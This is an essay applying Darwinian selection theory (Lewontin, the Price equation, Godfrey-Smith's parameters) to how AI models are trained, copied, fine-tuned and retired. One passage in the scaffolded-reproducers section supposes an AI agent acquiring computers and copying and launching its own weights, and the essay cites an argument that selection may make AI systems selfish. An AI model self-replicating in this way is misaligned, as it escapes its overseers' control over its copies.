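# Are AI systems a Darwinian population? The paradigm and marginal cases of natural selection as a test

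## Natural selection and how AI systems are made and copied

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because some members have traits that help them leave more offspring than others, and their offspring inherit those traits. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace described it in 1858 to explain how living things change and come to fit their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists later attempts to apply the idea to the immune system, the spread of cultural habits and quantum physics.

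A *Darwinian population* is a collection of things that vary, pass on traits and differ in reproduction, so that it can change by natural selection. The term comes from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who grades such populations from paradigm cases, in which selection can build complex adaptations, to marginal ones that barely qualify. AI systems look like candidates at first, because they come in many versions, newer versions resemble older ones, and some spread to millions of users while others disappear. How well they qualify depends on what selection requires and on how people build and copy them.

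### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard statement of the requirements comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out what he called the logical skeleton of Darwin's argument, and he reworded it more than once afterwards. In its later form it has three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
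- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members of the population.
- Differences in reproduction: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

The heredity condition should require the trait to pass from parent to offspring, rather than reproductive success. In 1970 Lewontin required reproductive success itself to run in families. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) gives a simple case where that is too strict. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable, but in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. The population has become taller even though reproductive success does not run in families.

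The resemblance between parent and offspring can be passed on by any mechanism. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve whether the resemblance came from Mendelian genes, from other material in the cell or from culture. The resemblance can also be weak. In Godfrey-Smith's version of the requirement, parent and offspring need only be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations.

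Natural selection does not require living matter. Lewontin's example, new at the time, was a set of test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and under some conditions the mutants were copied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with RNA copying. Both types doubled every minute without the chemical, but with it the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Starting from equal amounts, twenty minutes with the chemical would leave about 35 copies of the mutant for each copy of the original. The tube contained no organisms, but its molecules differed, served as templates for more of their kind, and were copied at different speeds.

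Lewontin's list does not include scarcity or random variation, though people associate both with Darwinism. He noted that two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Godfrey-Smith also saw no need to separate natural from artificial selection, a distinction he considered unimportant for biological theory. Engineers produce much of the variation in AI systems on purpose, and people choose what to keep, but neither fact rules AI out. Godfrey-Smith did add that selection may explain less when variation is not random.

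The conditions as stated also don't distinguish success due to an organism's traits from success due to luck. If lightning kills half a herd, the variants that happened to be in the other half leave more offspring. Biologists call this kind of change *drift*, and many of them define *fitness* as the number of offspring an individual can be expected to have, rather than the number it actually has. In an example from Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, an organism with an equal chance of having no offspring or ten has an expected number of five.

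### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, gave selection a general mathematical form in the early 1970s. His equation splits the change in a population's average trait, from one generation to the next, into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

- z is the value of some measurable trait in one parent, such as its height, and z̄ is the average over all parents. Δz̄ is the average among the offspring minus the average among the parents.
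- w is the number of offspring that a parent has, and w̄ is the average of that number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far high values of one go with high values of the other. To get it, take the average of w × z and subtract w̄ × z̄.
- Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its own offspring.
- E means the average over all parents. In E(w Δz), parents with many offspring therefore count for more.

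In a population of four plants, two have height 1 and two have height 2, so z̄ is 1.5. Each short plant leaves one offspring and each tall plant leaves three, so w̄ is 2. The average of w × z is (1 + 1 + 6 + 6)/4 = 3.5, and subtracting 2 × 1.5 gives a covariance of 0.5. Dividing by w̄ gives 0.25. If every offspring has exactly its parent's height, Δz is zero and so is the transmission term, E(w Δz)/w̄. The two short and six tall offspring have an average height of 1.75, which confirms the increase of 0.25.

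Now suppose one of each tall plant's three offspring is short. The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, stays at 0.25, because the parents and their numbers of offspring haven't changed. But a tall plant's offspring now average 5/3 in height, which is 1/3 less than their parent's height of 2. That makes w Δz equal to 3 × (−1/3) = −1 for each tall plant and 0 for each short one. The average over the four parents is −0.5, and dividing by w̄ gives −0.25. The two terms cancel, so the new generation, with four short plants and four tall ones, has the same average height as the old one, 1.5.

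All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in that case. The plants vary in height, tall parents have mostly tall offspring, and tall plants leave three times as many offspring as short ones. Godfrey-Smith uses a similar example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, to show that the conditions do not guarantee change, because the pattern of inheritance can undo the effect of selection.

The Price equation follows from arithmetic alone. Each parent contributes w offspring whose average trait is z + Δz, so the average over all offspring is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting z̄ and writing Cov(w, z) for E(wz) − w̄z̄ gives the equation's two terms. None of these steps depends on genes, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes Price's remark that the mathematics applies "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general".

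The Price equation holds for any two collections whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants, and Frank points out that the matching can be entirely arbitrary. Van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing, but defends it as a definition of selection that works in any domain. On either view, being able to write a Price equation for a set of AI models is no evidence that selection has shaped them. The evidence has to come from the size of the equation's terms, which show whether a trait is associated with the number of copies and how much of the trait is passed on to the next generation. Even then, the equation covers only one step, and its output is generally not enough to calculate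 the next.

### From training to retirement

Today's general-purpose AI systems are mostly *neural networks*, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its *weight*, and the weights determine how the network behaves. A training program runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, so nobody writes them by hand. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model or copy it exactly.

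The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into stages, of which *pretraining* uses the most computing power. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but is not tailored to a particular task. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

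*Fine-tuning* trains the base model further. Developers may use examples from one field, such as radiological images, or reward outputs that people prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. This changes the weights, and developers can make many different versions from one base model. A lighter method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. In *distillation*, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and need not receive any of its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

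Much of what users encounter lies outside the weights. A *prompt* is the text that a model receives when someone uses it, including any standing instructions from the company that runs it. A *scaffold* is the code, prompts, tools and memory that developers wrap around a model to make it act as an *agent*, which can plan and carry out a task with limited supervision. People therefore usually distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Developers can rewrite a prompt or a scaffold without changing the weights.

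To put a system into use, a company loads the weights onto its computers and runs many copies at once. Each running copy is an *instance*. Instances of the same model version share the same weights but differ in their prompts, tools and memory. After release, developers collect feedback, fine-tune the model again and connect it to databases of recent facts, so that they don't have to repeat pretraining. Eventually they release a *successor model*, which may be an older model's weights after more training or a newly pretrained network that shares only data, code and methods with the model it replaces.

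Older models then leave service. Anthropic retires models to make capacity for new releases, according to *Model deprecations*, its page for users of its Claude models, and customers who relied on an old model have to move to a newer one. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Unlike a dead organism, a retired model could come back unchanged, because Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Even permanent removal would not by itself amount to evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies faster than another and nothing reproduces, and he largely sides with those who say that such culling is part of the process but not enough for it.

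### Open-weight and closed models

Who can copy a model depends on whether its developer publishes the weights. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model this way, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, and run, alter and share them. The developer may still keep the training code and data private and attach licence conditions, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source.

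Closed and open-weight models differ most clearly after release. A company that hosts a closed model can change or withdraw every instance it runs, so it controls how many copies run and which versions survive. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control, and those decisions lie with everyone who has the file. Websites that distribute the model may take it down, but private copies remain, and nobody can make their owners install a fix. Theft could put a closed model in the same position, although there was no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

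Open-weight models are also close behind the leading closed models in ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to late 2025, put the lag at less than a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured an average lag of four months since January 2026.

### Why the question arises

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that natural selection will therefore tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that the conditions are only minimal criteria, and that processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes a further exchange in 2026, consisting of a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, his commentary on it and the authors' reply. The disagreement is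 mainly about how much follows if AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, and less about whether they can.

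## How the test sorts paradigm cases from marginal ones

Peter Godfrey-Smith set out his graded framework in a 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He began by objecting that short recipes like Lewontin's "attempt to perform two theoretical tasks at once" (quoted in O'Connor's 2012 review). The tasks are to describe every genuine case of evolution by natural selection and to describe a mechanism simply enough that anyone can see why it produces change. A recipe short enough to do the second will leave some cases out.

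His 2007 paper, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives an example that Lewontin's third condition does not cover. Every individual in a population splits into two exact copies of itself, but type A does so after one day and type B after two, because A has a more efficient metabolism. All individuals have the same number of offspring and grandchildren, yet type A takes over. If the population starts with one individual of each type, it has 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days.

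An obvious repair is to measure fitness as a rate of increase. For each type, let l(x) be the chance of surviving to age x, in days, and m(x) the number of offspring at that age. The type's daily growth factor, λ, is the number that solves this equation, where the sum runs over all ages:

1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x)

Type A has its two offspring at age one, so 1 = 2/λ and λ is 2. Type B has them at age two, so 1 = 2/λ² and λ is √2, or about 1.41. These factors predict the outcome correctly, but only because reproduction is asexual and the timetable never changes. In a sexual population, A parents can have B offspring and B parents can have A offspring. Godfrey-Smith cites Brian Charlesworth's standard work on populations of mixed ages, which concludes that no single number can serve as a genotype's fitness in such a population at every strength of selection.

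The biologist John Endler avoided such assumptions. His definition lists survival, fertility and mating ability as ways in which individuals can differ, without combining them into one measure. It covers more cases than Lewontin's, but better survival might cancel out worse mating ability, so one often can't predict from the definition whether a population will change.

In 2007 Godfrey-Smith advised separating the classification of past changes from the prediction of new ones. He summarized evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes differences in reproduction rates. This summary can be used to classify changes that have already happened, but not to predict that a change will occur. In his book he stopped looking for a sharp boundary and instead compared populations by how far they have each of several properties.

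### Minimal, paradigm and marginal populations

Godfrey-Smith calls the members of a Darwinian population *Darwinian individuals*, which can be organisms, cells, groups or something else. In a *paradigm case*, selection can build new and complex adaptations, such as eyes. A *marginal case* meets even Lewontin's basic conditions only approximately.

Some populations are neither paradigm nor marginal cases. Kim Sterelny gives the example of a worker ant's cells in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews and replies (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011). The cells divide, and daughter cells resemble their parent cells. Mutations make the cells differ, and some of the differences affect how well they reproduce. The cells therefore clearly qualify as a Darwinian population, but a minimal one, with very little potential for change.

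A population can fall short of the paradigm in two ways. It may be doubtful whether selection is happening at all, or selection may be happening with little effect. Boudry and Friederich group both kinds as "marginal or intermediate" cases. For AI it would be better to keep them apart, because weak selection among AI systems would still be selection, and a change in circumstances could strengthen it.

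### The five parameters

The book names five properties that separate paradigm cases from the rest:

- H, fidelity of heredity: how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- V, abundance of variation: how much the members differ in traits that could matter for reproduction.
- α, reproductive competition: how far one individual's reproduction reduces that of others.
- C, continuity or smoothness: how far small changes in traits bring only small changes in fitness.
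- S, dependence on intrinsic character: how far differences in reproduction come from what individuals are like in themselves, and not from luck or circumstances.

When H is very low, copying mistakes destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. Biologists call this an *error catastrophe*. Suppose bearers of a useful trait leave three offspring each and everyone else leaves two, but half of the bearers' offspring fail to inherit the trait. Each bearer then leaves an average of 1.5 offspring with the trait, fewer than the two everyone else leaves, so the trait gets rarer even though it is useful. H can also be too high, because perfect copying never produces anything new.

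When variation (V) is low, selection has few differences to act on. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because the viruses copy themselves with varying success but have no source of mutations.

C describes how smooth the *fitness landscape* is. This landscape is a map from possible designs to their fitness, which biologists picture as hills and valleys. A population can climb a smooth landscape by small steps, but on a rugged one most small steps lead into a valley, and the population gets stuck on a poor design although better ones exist. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's well-known model of the evolution of the eye assumes a smooth landscape, in which a slightly sharper image always makes an animal slightly fitter.

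If α is low, there may be several populations rather than one. Sterelny's example is the possums on two hills in Canberra, which seldom meet because part of the city lies between them. If α is high, a fitter variant displaces others throughout the population. Sterelny considers α only a first attempt at a complicated matter, because a tree competes with its neighbours and they compete with theirs, while two trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends competition as a core attribute and adds a condition based on how exchangeable the members are.

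S is the least familiar of the five. O'Connor illustrates it by contrasting limb length, which is intrinsic to an animal, with a lightning strike, which is not. When S is low, the individuals that reproduce most are mainly lucky, and the population drifts.

Natural selection produces little adaptation when the inherited advantage is only a lucky location. Possums tend to live near where they were born, so a possum in a good spot passes its location on, and after some generations more of the population lives there. But in Godfrey-Smith's words, "other than this physical wandering, not much can happen", and the possums themselves become no better adapted.

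Two further reviews of the book, by Burian (2010) and by Brigandt, explain how this changes the usual picture of drift. Biologists and philosophers often treat selection and drift as two forces that act together on a population. Godfrey-Smith replaces them with positions in one space, and most of what people call drift lies where S and C are both low. In his 2007 treatment, a trait evolved by selection if it was at least partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. S refines that yes-or-no test by allowing for degrees.

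Sterelny doubts that a trait must be intrinsic to an organism for selection on it to produce substantial evolutionary change. Living behind a deep, secure dam is not an intrinsic feature of a beaver, yet some early beavers must have built better dams than others and left more offspring as a result, and substantial evolution followed. He distinguishes circumstances that merely happen to an animal from those it makes and maintains. On his view, selection can produce substantial change when the causes of the resemblance between parents and offspring lie mostly within them, even if the resulting trait, like a good dam, lies partly outside.

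This seems right about beavers, and it affects how to score an AI system that succeeds because it is widely available. That availability is closer to the beaver's dam if the system's own abilities brought it about, and closer to the possum's hill if the system's owner happened to control a popular website.

### Body cells and de-Darwinization

The cells of the human body descend from single-celled organisms that competed with one another and whose number of descendants depended largely on their own traits. Body cells still divide, mutate and pass on their mutations, so they still form a Darwinian population. Their α has fallen because they compete much less than their ancestors did, except in cancer. Their S has fallen because whether a cell has descendants in the next human generation depends mainly on its location in the early embryo, which determines whether it joins the *germ line*, the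 cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. A mutant skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours doesn't increase its share of the cells in the next human generation.

Godfrey-Smith calls such a movement away from the paradigm *de-Darwinization*. It happened to cells as they became parts of larger organisms that were turning into good Darwinian individuals. He measures the larger organism's change with three more parameters: B for a narrow bottleneck between generations, G for a division between reproductive and other parts, and I for overall integration. Humans score high on all three because each of us begins as a single cell, only some of our cells can give rise to a new person, and the rest depend on one another to stay alive.

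De-Darwinization has no purpose, and it can reverse. Sterelny imagines a population of wolf packs that is at different times a marginal case, a clear but minimal case and a paradigm case, as packs become more or less integrated and more or less like the packs they came from. A verdict on AI systems in 2026 therefore applies only to their present position.

Depending on others for reproduction doesn't make a population less of a paradigm case. HIV can't reproduce without the machinery of the cells it infects, but Godfrey-Smith counts it as a paradigm evolver. David Queller, the third reviewer in the 2011 exchange, thought Godfrey-Smith was saying that such dependence makes a population less Darwinian, but Godfrey-Smith replied that this was not his view. Dependence makes reproduction fragile because the outside machinery may disappear, but selection can work at full strength while that machinery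 is available. AI models need people's computers and electricity to multiply, but that alone doesn't make them a marginal case.

### Spreading existing designs and producing new ones

In the early twentieth century, the botanist Hugo de Vries called natural selection "only a sieve". He argued that it could eliminate the unfit, but that something else had to produce the fit. Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection* responds by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A *distribution explanation* takes the existing variants as given and shows why some are common and others rare. An *origin explanation* shows how a population first came to contain a certain kind of individual. Almost everyone accepts that selection can explain distributions, but Godfrey-Smith argues that it is also essential to many origin explanations.

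His example is the eye. Suppose a collection of genes, X, contains everything needed to build an eye except one last mutation. X itself arises by mutation and is rare at first, so the last mutation will almost certainly happen in an individual without X, where it can't produce an eye. If X is useful for some other reason, selection makes it common, and many more individuals are then one mutation away from an eye.

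Suppose the last mutation needed for an eye occurs in one birth in a million. The chance that an eye appears in a given generation is 1 in 100,000 if parents with X have ten offspring, and about 63 percent if they have a million. By increasing the number of these offspring, selection changes where mutations are likely to happen, though it doesn't cause the mutations themselves.

This works only if the cycle repeats. Empedocles and Lucretius imagined an early period in which all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters died out. In their accounts, no new round of variation built on the survivors, so selection could not help produce new designs. Repetition also doesn't help when a single change to any background would produce the trait. Selection helps produce eyes and brains because they took many changes, each building on earlier ones.

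The sieve is also a poor picture because selection has to increase the absolute number of X to give the last mutation more chances to occur. If X merely declines more slowly than W, its share of the population rises, but the last mutation has fewer chances. When rabbits spread through Australia, many of the less fit ones multiplied along with the fittest, as bacteria do in ample broth. Once food or space runs short, a type can grow only at the expense of others.

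The eye example also shows why H and C matter so much in paradigm cases. Offspring have to inherit X reliably, or it will disappear before the last mutation occurs. X also has to be useful before the eye exists, which is more likely when the fitness landscape is smooth.

Download figures can show that one AI model is replacing another, which is a change in distribution. Showing that selection helps produce new designs would require evidence that a model's spread made a further design more likely, for example because more developers were working from that model.

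Complex designs can also arise in things that don't form a paradigm population. Sterelny's example is the bullhorn acacia, a tree that houses and feeds ants, which in turn guard it. The combination of tree and ants is intricate, but the two reproduce separately, and a young tree need not get its ants from the colony on its parent tree. These combinations therefore form a marginal population at best. Sterelny concluded that selection is not always weak in a marginal population.

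Godfrey-Smith replied by adding a second kind of origin explanation. In a *direct* explanation, a single population changes until it contains something new. In a *co-evolutionary* explanation, two or more populations evolve as parts of each other's environments, and the new thing is a combination of their members. The acacias and the ants are each good Darwinian populations, and their evolution together explains the partnership. An AI agent is also a combination, with a model from one source and prompts and tools from others. Even if whole agents scored low on the test, selection could still act strongly on their parts.

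### Dimensions that others have added

Godfrey-Smith called his list of parameters "obviously incomplete", and others have proposed additions. Daniel Dennett suggested two, including the difference between material and formal replication. A dividing cell gives its offspring some of its own matter, while a prion, a misfolded protein, makes other proteins fold as it does and contributes only its form. Godfrey-Smith had already accepted that formal reproduction can support Darwinian evolution, so the fact that a copied file of weights contains none of the original's matter does not count against AI systems being a Darwinian population.

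Dennett also distinguishes replication from persistence. Before anything on Earth could replicate well, some chemical networks and membranes lasted longer or grew faster than others, and Dennett thinks they could gain new features as they persisted. He compares them to a university's student body, which keeps some of its characteristics even though its members change every year. Godfrey-Smith had accepted that a persisting group may turn into another kind of group, but he thought persistence was less closely linked to novelty than reproduction is. Dennett objected that he gave no grounds for this. The eye example provides a reason, which is that reproduction creates many places where the next useful change could happen, while a thing that merely persists remains only one. An AI model that stayed in service for years without anyone building on it would therefore do little to increase the chance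 of a useful change.

*Evolution and Natural Selection* also distinguishes successful variants that spread by reproducing from those that a central mechanism keeps. In trial-and-error learning, the brain registers a good result and later produces similar behaviour, so the successful behaviour does not itself reproduce. An AI company does something similar if it notices that a training method worked and uses it again to build a new model from scratch. The method survives, but the earlier model has not reproduced as a bacterium does.

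Boudry and Friederich add a criterion, which is how far intelligent agents direct the process. They consider this addition the most important of all, and it is the one that bears most directly on AI. They argue that the more agents direct an evolutionary process, the less paradigmatically Darwinian it is. Engineers understand their designs to some extent, so they can make large changes and predict some of the effects. People also decide which designs to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think that control over what survives has greater consequences than control over what varies.

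Godfrey-Smith's work supports only half of this. His textbook lists undirected variation among the features that make a process more Darwinian. But he counts artificial selection as selection, and dog breeding could plausibly score high on all five of his parameters. Puppies resemble their parents, vary a good deal, compete for the chance to breed and succeed because of their own traits, and small changes in those traits usually have small effects. Breeders have produced very specialised animals this way.

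Human direction thus need not weaken selection. It changes which traits succeed, so it belongs in a separate column from the five parameters. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), compares it to a distinction that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw in their paper on evolvable AI. In *breeder* scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in *ecosystem* scenarios, selection arises in open environments without such control. We can know that AI systems are in a breeder scenario, and so that people are choosing, without knowing how effective their choices are.

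### How to score AI

O'Connor's main worry about the framework is that each parameter compresses too much into one number. H can differ from trait to trait within a single population. The problem is worse for C. One population's fitness landscape might be moderately smooth throughout, while another's is flat in one half, where changes make no difference to fitness, and rugged in the other. If C is an average, the two populations can get the same score although they will evolve quite differently.

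Godfrey-Smith foresaw such difficulties and proposed coarser scores of high, intermediate and low, or just high and low if necessary. He called the space "a heuristic device", an aid to thinking, and pointed out that a feature can be important even if no single number measures it.

O'Connor replies that coarser scores don't solve the problem, because neither of the two landscapes is obviously the one that should score high. Adding dimensions would separate them, but the framework would lose the simplicity that makes it useful. She still accepts it as a big-picture tool, and Queller likewise values it more for thinking about selection than for measuring it.

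O'Connor is right that scoring a parameter only as high, intermediate or low leaves out what we most need to know, but giving a reason for the score preserves much of that information. For example, two different populations could both score intermediate, one because most changes do nothing and the rest are ruinous, the other because every change has a moderate effect. AI can fairly be scored this way on each parameter if the reason is included. As Burian suggests, numbers can replace the rough grades where someone has measured an effect.

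The scores should also cover one kind of unit at a time, because the same material can score differently depending on how it is divided. To make genes easy to count, Queller proposed treating each letter of DNA as a Darwinian individual. Godfrey-Smith answered that a letter has only four possible states, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether small changes have small effects, and that its success depends heavily on the letters around it, which lowers S. Longer stretches of DNA do better on both counts, but nobody can say exactly where one ends and the next begins.

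A file of weights, a product such as ChatGPT and a popular prompt differ at least as much as a letter of DNA and a gene. Each multiplies in its own way, so each needs its own scores and its own definition of reproduction. Weights score high on H because computers copy them exactly, but that score doesn't measure how closely one product resembles the next.

Averaging a unit's five scores would be a mistake, because a high score on one parameter can't make up for a very low score on another. Body cells, for example, copy their DNA very faithfully, but even better copying would not get a skin cell's mutations into the next generation.

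## What counts as an individual AI and as its reproduction

Before counting an AI model's offspring, we have to decide what a single model is and what would count as another one. Botanists have the same difficulty with the quaking aspen. Hundreds or thousands of apparent trees can be shoots from one connected root system, so a grove may count as thousands of individuals or just one.

Lawyers and philosophers have their own reasons for counting AI systems. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for harm by AI agents, notes that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent often combines instances of several models. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, look for the part of a language model that might have a mind. Their candidates include the model in general, a chip running it and a persona that recurs across conversations. The evolutionary answer may differ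 from both, because a Darwinian individual, such as a gene, needs neither a mind nor legal responsibilities.

### Parents, offspring and generations

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book starts from three criteria for reproduction. There must be a new individual, specific existing individuals must be its main cause, and it must be the same kind of thing as those parents, in a broad sense. The criteria separate reproduction from growth, from the appearance of things without definite parents, and from the making of waste and artifacts.

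A new individual can be genetically identical to its parent. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended asexually from one plant are parts of a single scattered individual, like a large tree without a trunk. On that view, all copies of a file of weights would be one individual, and copying the file would be growth rather than reproduction. Godfrey-Smith objects that bacteria would then not be reproducing when they divide without mutating, and that if one strain spread through a dish because it could tolerate a toxin, this would not count as natural selection. By the same reasoning, identical files on two computers are two individuals.

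Reproduction also has to allow for multiplication. In the textbook chapter *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith contrasts reproduction with metamorphosis, in which one "parent" can have only one "offspring". If no member of a population can have more than one successor, some can leave more successors than others only while the population shrinks.

For the main candidates in AI, these criteria give the following answers:

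| Unit | Parent | Offspring | Generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running instance | Usually none | An instance that it launches, if any | One launch |
| Set of weights | The file that someone copies or fine-tunes | The copy or the fine-tuned file | One copying or one round of fine-tuning |
| Named release | An older release, if developers trained its weights further | The new release | One release to the next |
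| Product | Usually none | A separate product built from it | Unclear, because updates add no new product |
| Company lineage | An existing company | A company that its former staff found | One founding to the next |
| Agent with memory | The agent whose memory and settings someone copies | The copy, with that memory | One copying |
| Human–AI composite | A person with an AI system | A child with an AI system derived from the parent's | One human generation |

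Running instances usually have no parents. A company starts a thousand of them by loading the same weights a thousand times, and none of them causes the others. An agent that launches a second agent and writes its instructions comes closer to being a parent, though most of what the two share still comes from the weights.

A named release has a clear parent if developers started from an older model's weights, but not if they pretrained it from scratch. A product such as ChatGPT mostly changes without multiplying. When OpenAI puts a new model behind it, there is still one ChatGPT, so the update resembles growth or metamorphosis. Companies rarely multiply either, although staff sometimes leave to found a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

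An agent with memory reproduces if someone copies the memory and settings along with the model. More often, people assemble a new agent from a model, some tools and an empty memory. Such an agent has no parent. In this respect it resembles the partnership between acacias and ants, which forms anew in each generation.

The parts of an agent can therefore have quite different histories. Godfrey-Smith gives a natural example, Pinot meunier, a champagne grape that growers have propagated by cuttings for hundreds of years. Its outermost cell layer has a mutation that the layers beneath it lack. An outer cell in a French vine is more closely related to the outer cells of a vine in New Zealand than to the inner cells beside it. Likewise, two competing companies may build their agents around copies of the same model, with unrelated code around each. The vine still reproduces as a whole because every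 cutting contains all its layers, whereas an agent does so only if someone copies all its parts.

In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto rejects the assumption that something must be an individual to be a unit of selection. Godfrey-Smith's standard avoids much of this disagreement because it requires only that we can tell which individual came from which, and roughly where one ends and the next begins. Files of weights meet this standard easily, but agents and products often don't.

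### Models copied by people and servers

Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers into three kinds. *Simple reproducers*, such as bacteria, contain their own machinery for reproduction. *Collective reproducers*, such as animals and honey bee colonies, have parts that can themselves reproduce. *Scaffolded reproducers*, such as viruses and genes, depend on machinery outside themselves. A virus enters a cell and induces it to copy the viral genes and make protein coats for new virus particles. ("Scaffolded" here does not refer to the scaffold of an AI agent.)

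A file of weights is a scaffolded reproducer. Someone requests a download, a server reads the numbers and sends them, and the receiving computer writes them to a disk. The file does even less than a virus, because it does nothing to enter a computer or start the copying. It is more like a Red Delicious apple tree. Every tree of that variety derives from one tree in Iowa, which people propagated because they liked its apples.

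These categories are idealized, and many real cases fall between them. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that mitochondria are "on a road between simple and scaffolded". Mitochondria supply cells with energy and descend from free-living bacteria that lost their independence. An AI agent that could obtain computers, copy its weights onto them and start the copies would be moving the other way, from scaffolded toward simple reproduction. It would still need chips and electricity, but simple reproducers such as bacteria also need outside supplies.

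### Weights as a germ line

Godfrey-Smith finds the parameters B, G and I (bottleneck, germ line and integration) useful for collective reproducers but not for simple or scaffolded ones, so we wouldn't score a file of weights alone on them. We can still compare a deployed model to a body, with the weights as its germ line and the running instances as its other cells, and see how far the analogy holds.

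For a closed model in a simple chat service, the comparison with a body's cells holds fairly well for G, the degree to which reproduction is limited to specialized parts. The instances answer questions and shut down, and nothing in their conversations changes the weights. Only the copies on the company's training computers can become parents of a later model, much as only egg and sperm cells can give rise to a child. With an open-weight model, anyone who runs a copy can also fine-tune it, so every copy is a potential parent and G is low, as in a plant that can regrow from almost any cutting.

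G also falls when companies use conversations as training data. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey compares retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. But a single conversation among millions has little effect on the next model, and the next model isn't another conversation. The effect is more direct when someone copies an agent together with its memory, because the copy starts with what the original recorded while working. Oak trees also pass on changes from their bodies, since a mutation in a growing branch can end up in that branch's acorns. A mutation in a person's arm can't reach their children.

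The comparison with a body is also weaker because instances of a model don't ordinarily multiply on their own. An animal's body cells can multiply at the body's expense, as in cancer, and a separate germ line limits what they can gain by doing so. Keeping a model's instances separate from its weights doesn't suppress any competition among them. A deployed model is therefore not really a collective reproducer, and a high G means less for it than for a mammal.

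The bottleneck, B, matters in animals because each new body grows from one cell. A mutation in that cell can affect the whole body, and the body's cells start out almost genetically identical. Instances loaded from one file are alike in the same way. But fine-tuning starts from all of the parent's weights, often billions of them, and adjusts some or all of them. Because the child doesn't grow from anything small, there is less of a bottleneck than even in aspen reproduction, where each new trunk grows from a narrow part of the roots.

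In distillation, a student model may learn from only 1,000 of its teacher's outputs. These outputs are more like a small contribution from one of two parents than like a fertilised egg, even though their small number makes distillation look more like a bottleneck. A student that can learn so much from so few examples already has weights of its own, usually from another pretrained model, and these supply most of its abilities.

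The initial checkpoint, the saved weights that training starts from, doesn't provide a bottleneck either. A pretrained checkpoint is as large as the model that training produces, and a checkpoint of random numbers passes on nothing from an earlier model. When a company pretrains from scratch, the nearest thing to an egg is its training code and settings, because a small change in them can affect the whole network. These descend from earlier code and settings, and the previous model need not contribute to them.

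Even in living things, a bottleneck may not produce complexity directly. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared many species and found no significant association between a strict single-cell bottleneck and the number of cells or cell types. But species with such a bottleneck tended to set aside their germ line early, which may reduce conflict among cells and so allow more cell types to evolve. A narrow stage in AI training would not bring that benefit, because AI instances have little conflict to reduce.

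Integration (I) is high for a neural network, because most of its layers are of little use without the others. It is lower for a product, because a company can replace the search tool or the model without changing the rest.

### One base model and its fine-tunes

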